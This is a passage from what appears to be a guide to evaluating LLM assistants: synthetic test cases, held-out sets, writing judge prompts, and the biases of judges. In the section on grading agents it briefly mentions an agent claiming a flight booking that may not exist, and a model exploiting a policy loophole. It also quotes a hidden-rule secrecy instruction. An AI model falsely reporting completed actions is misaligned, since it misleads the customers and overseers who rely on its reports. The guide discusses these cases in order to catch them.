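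Software can do part of the filtering. The *STELLAR* system converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two messages as duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.8. The retailer should check some of these pairs, since "opened headphones" and "unopened headphones" may score as near-duplicates but need opposite answers. A second model can flag messages that the policy doesn't answer. The team should discard those that came from a muddled combination but keep some that customers might well send. For these, the acceptable answer is to say that it doesn't know and offer a member of staff. The Warsaw students' questions suggest that such messages could be common.

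Finally, people check the generated cases. Two experts who hadn't worked on *STELLAR* reviewed 50 generated requests and found an average of 93.5% valid. Reviewers of a large set have to rely on a sample like this, but the returns specialist can read all 70 cases in under two hours, at a minute and a half each.

### Questions and answers generated from documents

When an application answers from documents, a team can also generate test cases from those documents. The team gives a model one passage, asks it to write a question that the passage answers, along with the answer, and stores the passage, question and answer together. Code can then check whether the retrieval step finds the right passage, and the judge can compare the application's reply with the stored answer.

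Writing each question from a single passage covers the documents thoroughly with little work, but such questions rarely require a second passage. A customer who wants to return a laptop and the headphones that came with it needs information from two sections of the returns policy. The team can generate such cases by giving the model two related passages, asking for a question that requires both, and checking that it can't be answered from either one alone.

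A common filter runs each question through a search engine and keeps it only if the results include the passage it was written from. This round-trip check catches questions that no longer match their source, but it also throws away good questions that the search engine can't handle, which are the most useful ones for testing retrieval. A team that uses the check should run it with a different search method from the one it is testing, and have a person read some of the rejected questions.

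### Simulated users

Many customers start with a vague complaint. They say that their headphones are no good, and the assistant has to find out whether the headphones are faulty or merely disappointing. A second language model can play the customer to test how well the assistant does this. Maiorano's release check, for example, includes conversations of several turns built around personas.

The instructions for a simulated customer should include a personality, a goal (a refund), the facts it knows (bought 12 days ago, no sound on the left side), the facts it mentions only if asked (the fault) and a point at which it gives up (after three unhelpful replies). Without the last two, the simulation may produce the kind of helpful, patient rider that misled Lyft. The team can compare simulated conversations with real ones on message length, number of turns and how often the customer leaves before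 getting an answer. If the simulated customers almost never leave, they are probably too patient.

Simulated users also make two versions harder to compare. If the candidate's first reply differs from the baseline's, the simulated user responds differently and the conversations diverge. A simpler test is to replay a real conversation up to a chosen point and grade only the next reply. Both versions then answer the same message, but the team can't see how either would handle the rest of the conversation.

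### Searching for inputs that fail

The methods so far choose situations in advance, while *STELLAR* uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. The car assistant's requests vary in content (such as the type of venue and its rating), style and disturbances such as missing or misheard words, giving about 11.7 million possible combinations. The program first picks 20 combinations at random, has GPT-4o-mini write the requests and sends them to the assistant. A judge scores the wording of each reply, while code compares the recommended venue with what the driver asked for.

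The program builds the next round from the combinations with the worst scores. It swaps values between two of them and changes a few at random, as in biological evolution. For example, it might combine requests for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 into one for an Italian bar rated 5. It repeats this for two or three hours. Sorokin and colleagues tested the method on language models' safety and on two navigation assistants, one of them BMW's. The method found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other methods did in the same time, and up to 4.3 times as many.

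Some of those failures may be the judge's errors rather than the assistant's. On the navigation task, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.71 against those of BMW staff, measured on only 30 question-and-answer pairs. A search that rewards low scores favors inputs the judge wrongly marks down as much as inputs the assistant handles badly, so a person should confirm each failure before it enters the evaluation set.

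The search also tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) rewarded the program for finding failures unlike those it already had, and regularly replaced some of its passing tests with new ones. On BMW's navigation assistant, the original search found an average of 196 failures per run, compared with 147 for the more varied search and 125 for random testing. They then sorted failures into groups and drew equally large samples from each method. On the open-source navigation assistant, the original search's sample covered 75% of the groups and the varied search's sample covered 86%.

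Random testing matched the varied search on the same measure, with samples that also covered 78% of the groups on average across all five applications. So the search mainly helps a team find more failures in the same time, rather than a wider range of failures in a sample of a given size. But on BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, guided search clearly beat random testing with only one of three models. A small team could reasonably begin with random combinations and try a search once those stop producing failures.

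### Do synthetic sets rank systems correctly?

Teams often assume that generated questions are close enough to real ones. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), for instance, tests a customer-support system on generated questions that it describes as resembling real support interactions. A retailer choosing between two versions of such a system can still use an imperfect set, even one that is too easy for both versions, if it ranks them in the right order.

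Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on four collections of documents. Two were public, and two came from the software company Pega, where users had asked the questions and experts had edited the answers. Each collection had between 94 and 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each. The researchers ranked several systems on both sets and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

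τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

They first compared four retrieval settings, which returned at most one passage, five passages, ten passages, or ten passages that met a minimum relevance score. The rankings mostly agreed, with tau averaging 0.84 on one measure of how closely answers matched the reference and 0.67 on two others. They then compared five language models with the retrieval settings fixed. Agreement varied widely, and for some measures the synthetic set tended to reverse the human order.

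These figures are rough because four systems make only six pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. It is also easy to distinguish a system that retrieves one passage from one that retrieves ten. The retailer should still give more weight to the poor result for language models than to the good result for retrieval. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that simple, specific questions leave less room for models to differ, and that questions from GPT-4o may favour GPT-4o. A prompt edit that shortens answers changes their style but not retrieval, so it looks more like the second experiment, although neither experiment tested prompt edits.

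Retrieval comparisons can also go wrong. Kucia and Gawlik tried three retrieval set-ups on their two sets and measured how often the right page was among the first five results. They could use only the 165 student questions that had a right page to find.

| Retrieval set-up | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
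| Search by meaning, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords combined, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The combined search did better on the generated questions but no better on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, which slightly overstates the result, because the difference between 52.7% and 54.5% is only three questions. But a team that relied on the generated set would have chosen a search eight times slower than the fastest one, with no benefit to its users. Keyword matching helps with long questions that share words with the page, but a question like "Timetable?" has few words to match. Van Elburg and colleagues' retrieval rankings may have held up because they mainly varied the number of passages retrieved, which depends less on the wording of the question.

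A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, matching the best real retriever, but 23.3% on the generated set. A team needs real questions to learn how the system will do in use, and a set spread evenly across the pages to check that it isn't just good at a few popular ones.

Evidence from web search is slightly more encouraging. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared search systems on 51 real queries and 31 generated ones. Systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, and those built on GPT models did particularly well on queries from GPT-4. The systems' rankings on the two sets were still moderately to highly similar, although 31 queries is a small sample for ranking systems.

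In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), generated queries gave retrieval results close to those of the original queries in nearly every comparison. The one exception was a search by meaning, which did better on the real queries. The team had adapted its generator to imitate an existing set of queries and generated queries about the same 100 Wikipedia articles, so the mix of topics couldn't change. The retailer can do something similar by generating cases on each topic in proportion to how often customers raise it. It can then rank a few old versions of the assistant on its real cases and again on its synthetic ones. If the rankings differ, it should trust the one from the real cases.

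### Common faults and their repairs

Generating more questions adds little variety to an evaluation set. In the Warsaw study, a random 165 of the 1,851 generated questions covered 93% of the topics in the full set. The rest reached more pages but added few new kinds of request. New kinds have to come from traces or from people who deal with customers. Within its existing topics, a team can increase variety by generating about four times as many cases as it needs and keeping those least like one another. In an experiment described below, this also reduced a bias towards the generating model.

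Questions that are too easy often contain words the user couldn't know yet. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) used eight models to generate 77,004 search queries for 100 situations for which people had also written queries. When the situation was a friend's worry about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, people searched for the disease's symptoms, while a model's output included "prion disease" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob". With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of the models' queries included at least one concept that was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the situation and from every human query. Telling the models to avoid unsupported terms reduced this to 20.7%. Generating many candidate queries and choosing the one with the fewest such concepts eliminated them in 99 of the 100 situations, and five candidates were enough for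 95% of those situations.

More capable models won't necessarily fix this, since GPT-5.4 used such concepts more often than GPT-4.1 did. The detector is crude, and reviewers thought only 45.5% of the concepts they checked would really have required research. The retailer could generate five messages for each combination and reject those with policy terms that never appear in customers' own messages. A person should decide the doubtful cases. Models asked to judge what an ordinary user would know agreed with one another but only weakly with people, because they tended to treat their own knowledge as common knowledge.

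Wrong reference answers do the most direct damage, because they cause correct responses to fail. In the laptop case, every version of the assistant that gave the correct 14-day limit would have failed. To catch these errors, a second model can answer from the same passage without seeing the first answer, and the specialist can review any disagreements. Both models can make the same mistake, so she should also read a random sample of the answers they agree on, and all of those about safety or large refunds.

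The last fault, favouring the model that wrote the questions, matters when a team is choosing between models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and then translate all three sets. For translations into English from four languages with little training data, an independent scoring program ranked each model slightly higher on its own test than on the other two, by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place in a ranking of three. When the model that wrote the test also judged the translations, its advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place (judges' preference for their own output is a separate problem). *Silencer* (2025) also finds that tests favour the models that generate them, and attributes this to a combination of causes.

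This bias may be a smaller problem for an English-language retailer. Xu and colleagues report near-zero bias on English chat prompts, and their figures support this for Gemini and Claude. However, GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it, roughly as much as in Bemba, a language of Zambia. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the advantage in the translation tests but didn't reliably remove it. The safest fix is to have the cases written by a model family that isn't in the comparison. If every suitable family is being compared, the team can take an equal share of cases from each and check that the winner also wins on the cases people wrote.

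### Keeping the set up to date

An evaluation set, like code, needs version numbers because it changes. If the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 21, the specialist has to correct every reference answer that mentions it, and scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Each case should include its source, the version of the policy it relies on and who last checked it. Each result should include the version of the set used.

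New failures are the best source of new cases. Kulkarni and colleagues found problems in live conversations that their synthetic sets had often missed, including rare file formats, prompts that exceeded the model's length limit and vague questions. They turned some into labelled tests and based new synthetic cases on others. Maiorano's set grew from 59 scenarios to 133 over more than 20 releases, and some of the new scenarios came from real sessions and from builds that the release check had stopped. The application's success rate fell somewhat as harder scenarios were added, but it wasn't necessarily getting worse. A team that adds cases therefore has to run the baseline again on the new set.

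The comparison is still unfair if the retailer adds 20 cases because the current assistant failed them. Almost any candidate will look better on those cases, because they target the current assistant's weaknesses and leave out the candidate's. They can show whether a particular problem is fixed, but the team should compare overall quality on cases it chose without looking at how either version performed. The same applies to failures found by a search like *STELLAR*'s.

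Some cases stop being informative. If the last ten versions have all passed a question about the returns address, it can't help the team choose between new versions. The retailer can move that case to the regression suite and run it less often, but should delete a case only when the product or policy it covers no longer exists. The swollen-battery case stays no matter how many versions pass it, because a single failure would matter more than the cost of running it.

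The remaining danger is that the team improves its test scores without serving customers better. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and it can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer can see 140 cases, including 30 borderline ones, each of which any reasonable prompt passes about half the time. She tries 20 equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that prompt will pass about five more cases than a typical one. This gain of nearly four percentage points is entirely luck, and it is twice the difference between the two versions of the returns assistant.

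For this reason the retailer should hold back the other 60 cases. Developers can read and tune against the 140, but they see only the total score on the held-out set, and only when a candidate is nearly ready for release. Variants of the same conversation must go on the same side of the split, or the held-out set will contain near-copies of cases the developers have already fixed. Nobody should use a held-out case as an example in the assistant's prompt. If someone has to read a held-out failure to understand it, that case moves to the open set and a new one replaces it.

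A developer who runs 20 prompts on the held-out set and picks the one with the best total score has tuned to that set, even if she never reads the cases. The team should log each use of the set and regularly replace some of its cases, preferably with recent conversations that no one has used for tuning.

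## Writing the judge

A judge is code that makes an ordinary call to a language model. It fills a template with the criterion, the evidence and the answer to grade, sends it to the model, and turns the reply into a verdict the pipeline can count. The team writes a template for each criterion and keeps it under version control like the rest of its code.

### From prompt to verdict

One of the retailer's criteria might be that every deadline in an answer matches the returns policy. In the complete prompt below, the pipeline replaces the words in braces for each test case.

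```
You are checking one answer from a shop's returns assistant.

CRITERION
Every deadline stated in the answer matches the policy text.

PASS: Every deadline in the answer matches the policy text for
this customer's item in length and start date.
Different wording is fine. An answer that states no deadline passes.
FAIL: At least one deadline in the answer differs from the policy text.
UNKNOWN: The answer states a deadline, but the policy text gives none
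for this item.

Judge only the deadlines. Ignore tone, length and any other merits or
faults. Use only the policy text, not what you know about other shops.

EXAMPLE 1
Policy text: You may return laptops within 14 days of purchase.
Answer: You have two weeks from the day you bought it.
Result: {"answer_quote": "two weeks from the day you bought it",
"policy_quote": "within 14 days of purchase", "verdict": "PASS",
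"reason": "Two weeks is 14 days, and both run from purchase."}

EXAMPLE 2
Policy text: You may return unopened items within 30 days of purchase.
Answer: Of course! Just send it back within 30 days of it arriving.
Result: {"answer_quote": "within 30 days of it arriving",
"policy_quote": "within 30 days of purchase", "verdict": "FAIL",
"reason": "The answer counts from delivery, the policy from purchase."}

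GRADE THIS ANSWER
Policy text: {policy_text}
Customer's question: {question}
Answer: {answer}

Reply with one JSON object with the fields answer_quote, policy_quote,
verdict and reason, in that order. If the answer states several
deadlines, quote one that fails, if any does. Leave a quote empty if
there is nothing to quote.
```

The second example is borderline, since a judge that compared only the numbers would pass it. An answer with no deadline passes because the team has a separate criterion for missing conditions. Without that criterion, an assistant could get a perfect score on this one by never mentioning a deadline.

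The UNKNOWN verdict follows Anthropic's advice to give the judge an option for cases where it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't make something up. The pipeline should count these verdicts separately, because a run of them usually means that some test cases contain the wrong section of the policy.

Many providers can force a model's reply into a fixed structure, which avoids most parsing failures. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, relies on this feature. The retailer's code can also check that one quotation appears in the answer and the other in the policy, which catches a judge that has invented a line of the policy.

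Now suppose a customer asks about unopened headphones and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry they weren't right for you! You have 60 days to send them back, and I can email you a label." The policy allows 30 days. If the judge's prompt contains only the question and this reply, and asks whether the reply is accurate and helpful, the judge has no reason to object. The reply is polite and specific, and some shops do allow 60 days. A more capable model wouldn't help, because nobody can work out this shop's policy by reasoning. With the policy text in the prompt, the judge only has to compare two numbers:

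```
{"answer_quote": "You have 60 days to send them back",
"policy_quote": "within 30 days of purchase", "verdict": "FAIL",
"reason": "The answer gives 60 days and the policy gives 30."}
```

In *LLM Evaluation*, the developer Raja (2026) uses the same mistake as an example and describes a similar real case. Raja had two judges check an article about coding agents. One saw only the finished page and passed it. The other also had the source code the article described and reported eight faults. Nobody labelled those faults independently, so some may have been false alarms.

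The policy text in the judge's prompt should be the section stored in the test case, not the one the assistant retrieved. If the assistant fetched the laptop policy for a question about headphones and answered "14 days", its answer would match the retrieved text despite coming from the wrong policy. Live conversations have no test case, so the judge can only check whether the answer is faithful to what the assistant retrieved.

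### Reference answers

Anything that tells the judge what is correct, including a reference answer, can do the same job as the policy text. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) measured how much this matters by having six inexpensive model configurations grade the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national examinations under three conditions. Lin measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers.

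| What the judges had | Agreement (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, where one existed, and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks when judges did not have the official answer. Judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on mathematics questions they could solve themselves, but they lost about two thirds of that ability on questions they could check only against the key. A judge would likewise need a key to check an answer about a shop's return window. No person graded these answers, so Lin's figures show that the judges agreed, not that they were right. The figures also don't justify leaving out definitions of pass and fail, because some qualities, such as whether a reply sounds curt, have no answer key.

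A reference answer can also cause a judge to fail correct answers that are worded differently. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models against 2,458 human yes-or-no labels on research reports and coding sessions. Even the strongest models sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as specific wording, and sometimes accepted partial evidence as complete. A test case that lists the facts an acceptable answer must contain is safer than one that supplies a reference paragraph.

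Telling the judge to be strict is a poor substitute for a precise definition. When Peng and colleagues required each criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied, accuracy on coding sessions rose by 11.8 points for one model and fell by 9.2 for another.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and scales

Judges seem to agree with people more often when the verdict is yes or no. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, three judges matched human grades with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria. With a middle grade for partial success, the scores fell to 0.53–0.57. Some of that drop occurs because three grades allow more ways to disagree than two.

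If a team does need a scale, its length makes some difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. Agreement varied far more between tasks. On the 0 to 5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing and 0.517 for rating open-ended chat answers.

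*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. With the stronger of its two judges, scores were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three larger models. But scores usually worked better for training other models, because they distinguished between answers that would have received the same verdict. A release gate only has to count acceptable answers, so a team that uses a scale must still choose a cut-off and justify it. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore the better default for a gate, while a scale suits qualities such as tone that the team only wants to follow over time.

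### G-Eval and probability-weighted scores

Some judges produce scores such as 3.8 although their prompt allows only whole numbers. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It gave a model a task description and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5, and had the model write its own evaluation steps. It then added those steps to the prompt and asked for a score.

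They noticed that models chose the same number too often, commonly a 3, and almost never gave fractions, so many summaries tied. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it produces one, and Liu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average:

score = *p*(1) × 1 + *p*(2) × 2 + … + *p*(5) × 5.

Weighting each possible score by its probability can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose 4 is the judge's most likely score for two answers, with a probability of 60% each time. If the first answer also has a 30% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 3, its weighted average is 4.2. If the second has a 10% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 3, its average is 3.8. Using only the most likely score would give both answers a 4. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers prompted it 20 times and used the proportion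 of each score instead.

G-Eval's rankings of summaries had an average correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. The weighting contributed little with GPT-4, where the correlation was 0.502 without it. With the older GPT-3.5, it raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

Later work supports the averaging more than the written reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average beat the single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. Averaging worked even better when the judge didn't explain itself first, because after an explanation nearly all the probability fell on one score. With a small Llama model, removing the explanation raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.7% to 79.3%, but with GPT-4o the gain was only 0.6 points. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental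 Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, still uses weighted scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The retailer can apply the same idea to a yes-or-no criterion if its judge model provides probabilities. Reviewing an answer that passes with a probability of 55% is a better use of the specialist's time than reviewing one that passes with 99%.

### One criterion per call or several

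The retailer could save money by asking about deadlines, missing conditions and promised exceptions in a single call, because the judge would read the policy and the answer only once. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each criterion, and the evidence suggests that this matters most for long inputs. Peng and colleagues found that combining criteria had small, mixed effects on research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens. On coding sessions averaging 49,000 tokens, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

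Another worry is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the grades on others. People are prone to it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 judges with human raters on two sets of essays, each graded by two people. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible person who graded the same set.

A returns answer and its section of policy are short, so combining criteria in one call might do little harm. But separate calls are easier to maintain, because the team can rewrite one criterion without affecting the verdicts on the others. At the prices used earlier, judging all 400 answers on a second criterion costs another 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

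### Grading alone or comparing two outputs

A judge can also grade pairwise, reading the baseline's and the candidate's answers together and saying which is better. This can detect differences too small to change a pass into a fail. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people's preferences 90.5% of the time when it compared two answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Smaller models often did better with separate scores. Judges can favour an answer for its position, so the team has to show each pair in both orders, which takes two calls.

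The main drawback of using comparisons as a gate is that the winning answer may still be wrong. If both versions wrongly tell the customer that she has 60 days, the judge will choose the more pleasant one. The retailer should grade facts with separate pass-or-fail verdicts and compare answers only on qualities such as clarity, after both have passed.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many teams ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, on the theory that this improves the decision. Zhang and colleagues tested the order with two small judges. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and the explanation supported the verdict more often in seven. They suggest that a weak judge's reasoning can lead it to the wrong verdict. However, judges that gave the verdict first also passed more outputs, including more bad ones,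 and in a release check passing a bad output is more dangerous than rejecting a good one.

The order probably matters less for reasoning models, which work through a problem before writing a visible reply. In Lin's experiment, raising the reasoning effort with the official answer available changed the average grade by less than 1% of full marks, but it made grades more repeatable, halving the spread when the smallest judge graded the same answer again.

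The retailer's prompt is a compromise. The judge must find the relevant lines before it decides, which leaves a record that code can check, but it explains its decision only afterwards. None of these experiments tested that layout, so the team should try both orders on human-labelled answers.

### Choosing the judge model

If the evidence is short and includes the right answer, a cheap model may be enough. In Lin's main experiment, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Six configurations that cost more gave nearly the same grades as the cheap judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. These two are small only compared with the larger models in their families, so a much weaker model could still fail.

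Differences between the models are clearer when the evidence is longer and messier. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on cases where the correct answer is no, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
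| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models nearly matched individual annotators in June 2026, and newer ones have come out since. The smallest model performed close to chance on research reports.

Small models trained specifically to give verdicts are a newer option. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. In 27 comparisons with the three general-purpose judges, each was significantly less accurate in at most six. Jev gave about 5,000 verdicts in 29 seconds for six cents, while GPT-5.6 Luna took 14 minutes and cost 29 times as much. These savings could matter to a company that grades millions of live conversations. For the retailer's 400 answers, Jev would save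 a few cents and about a minute, but the developers would lose the explanations that help them understand a failure.

The judge should come from a different model family than the assistant, because models can favour their own output. Lin found no sign of this when judges had the official answer, but the precaution takes no extra effort. The team should pin the judge to a dated version, as with the assistant's model. When the provider retires that version, the team can have the old and new judges grade the same saved answers before switching, to see which verdicts change. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Dropbox needed specialised judges for some languages and technical subjects, so a retailer that trades in several countries should check its judge in each language separately.

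### One judge or a panel

A panel of judges from different companies should in theory outvote one member's mistakes. *GIM* uses five small models to grade every response. But Lin found that average reliability was about the same with six judges (0.922) as with two (0.923). Adding a second judge mainly protected against happening to pick a poor first judge.

A panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members make. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the errors about which Jev was most confident, the general-purpose judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may reflect a different standard, because many of the criteria were graded scales for things like essay quality, on which the models tended to be harsher than people.

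A panel of judges can catch some errors on clear factual criteria, but fewer than its size suggests, because the judges share more errors than chance would predict. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models had 16.1% of their errors in common on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, which they call surprisingly low. But if two judges each got 8% of verdicts wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the verdicts that either got wrong, roughly a quarter of the overlap found on research reports.

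Asking one judge several times is simpler and smooths out random variation. In the same study, most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and the benefit was larger for coding sessions. More votes can't fix an error that the judge makes every time. The retailer already has a better use for a second judge, since the specialist can use its disagreements with the first to choose which answers to read.

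### Grading an agent

Suppose the retailer now lets the assistant issue refunds, which makes it an agent. A courteous and accurate message is useless if the customer never gets her money. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says "Your flight has been booked" when there may be no reservation in the database. Code therefore checks what the assistant did, as in Anthropic's refund case, and the judge reads only the reply.

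For a customer who is owed $80 for unopened headphones, the checks might be:

| Check | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| There is one refund, for $80, on the right order | Database after the run | Code |
| The identity check succeeded before the refund | Tool calls in the trace | Code |
| The assistant opened only this customer's orders | Tool calls in the trace | Code |
| The reply gives the correct amount and payment date | Refund record and reply | Judge |

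Two of these checks cover the assistant's steps because the final state can't reveal the fault. The database would look the same if the assistant had paid the refund without verifying who was asking. But Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody planned for. Here, the assistant can read the policy either before or after it looks up the order.

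Even a check of the final state can fail a good solution. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the test marked it as a failure. A retailer might not want its assistant to use loopholes in its refund policy, so the test case should state whether using a loophole counts as success.

Each run needs a fresh copy of the database, because a refund left over from an earlier run could make a broken assistant pass. The team should also test the graders with a run that a person completed correctly, which should pass every check, and one in which the assistant does nothing, which should fail. Code checks need this testing as much as judges do. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…".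 After Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

Judges are least reliable when they have to search a long trace. Peng and colleagues give the example of an assistant instructed never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and quotes the rule. The judge detects the refusal and passes the reply, although the criterion was about keeping the rule hidden. The retailer can have code extract the relevant parts of the trace, so that the judge only has to compare one refund record with one reply.

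A case should pass only if all four checks pass, but the report should also show each result separately so the developer knows which problem to fix. An assistant that verifies the customer and finds the order but can't complete the refund has a different problem from one that issues refunds without verifying the customer.

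## Known errors of judges and how to test for them

Judge models became popular largely because of a result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six chatbots answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. GPT-4 agreed with a person's choice 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. In the same experiments, judges changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places, preferred padded answers and accepted wrong solutions to maths problems. Newer models make some, but not all, of these errors less often. A team can test its own judge for most of these errors with a few dozen answers.

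The 85% agreement figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it leaves out ties and the comparisons on which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the two answers were swapped. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 therefore did as well as a person, but on a task where people often disagreed. Its agreement with people rose from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A retailer comparing two versions of the same assistant can expect agreement closer to 70%.

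### High agreement can hide missed failures

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are bad. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. A judge that passes 98% of the good answers but rejects only 20 of the 50 bad ones also agrees about 95% of the time. This second judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is 98%, but its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects, is only 40%. Customers would receive the other 30 bad answers.

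Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a pass rate. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, an application that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. The errors raise the weaker application's score and lower the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 45 percentage points to 27.

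A judge's raw agreement with people can look much better than its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% on the MT-Bench questions but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if three verdicts were equally common. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them, which could explain some of the gap.

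A team can check specificity directly by taking 50 correct answers, changing one fact in each (for example, 30 days to 60 days), and counting how many the judge still passes. This test can reveal a poor judge but can't prove that a judge is good, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

A judge's errors also don't necessarily cancel when the team compares two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored judges by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, which gives 0 for a judge that can't tell good from bad and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When a judge's errors differ this much between systems, the better system can look worse.

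### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues measured how much an answer's position matters by generating pairs of similar answers and showing each pair to judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%.

The 2026 results vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost neutral at 0.002, while Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192, chose one position about 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always fairer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the older GPT-4o. Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending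 on the judge and the prompt.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls this bias negligible because five judges had bias scores of at most 0.04. But the test used pairs of identical answers and let the judge declare a tie. It was probably too easy, since Zheng and colleagues had already seen judges call identical answers a tie and still reverse their verdicts on similar ones.

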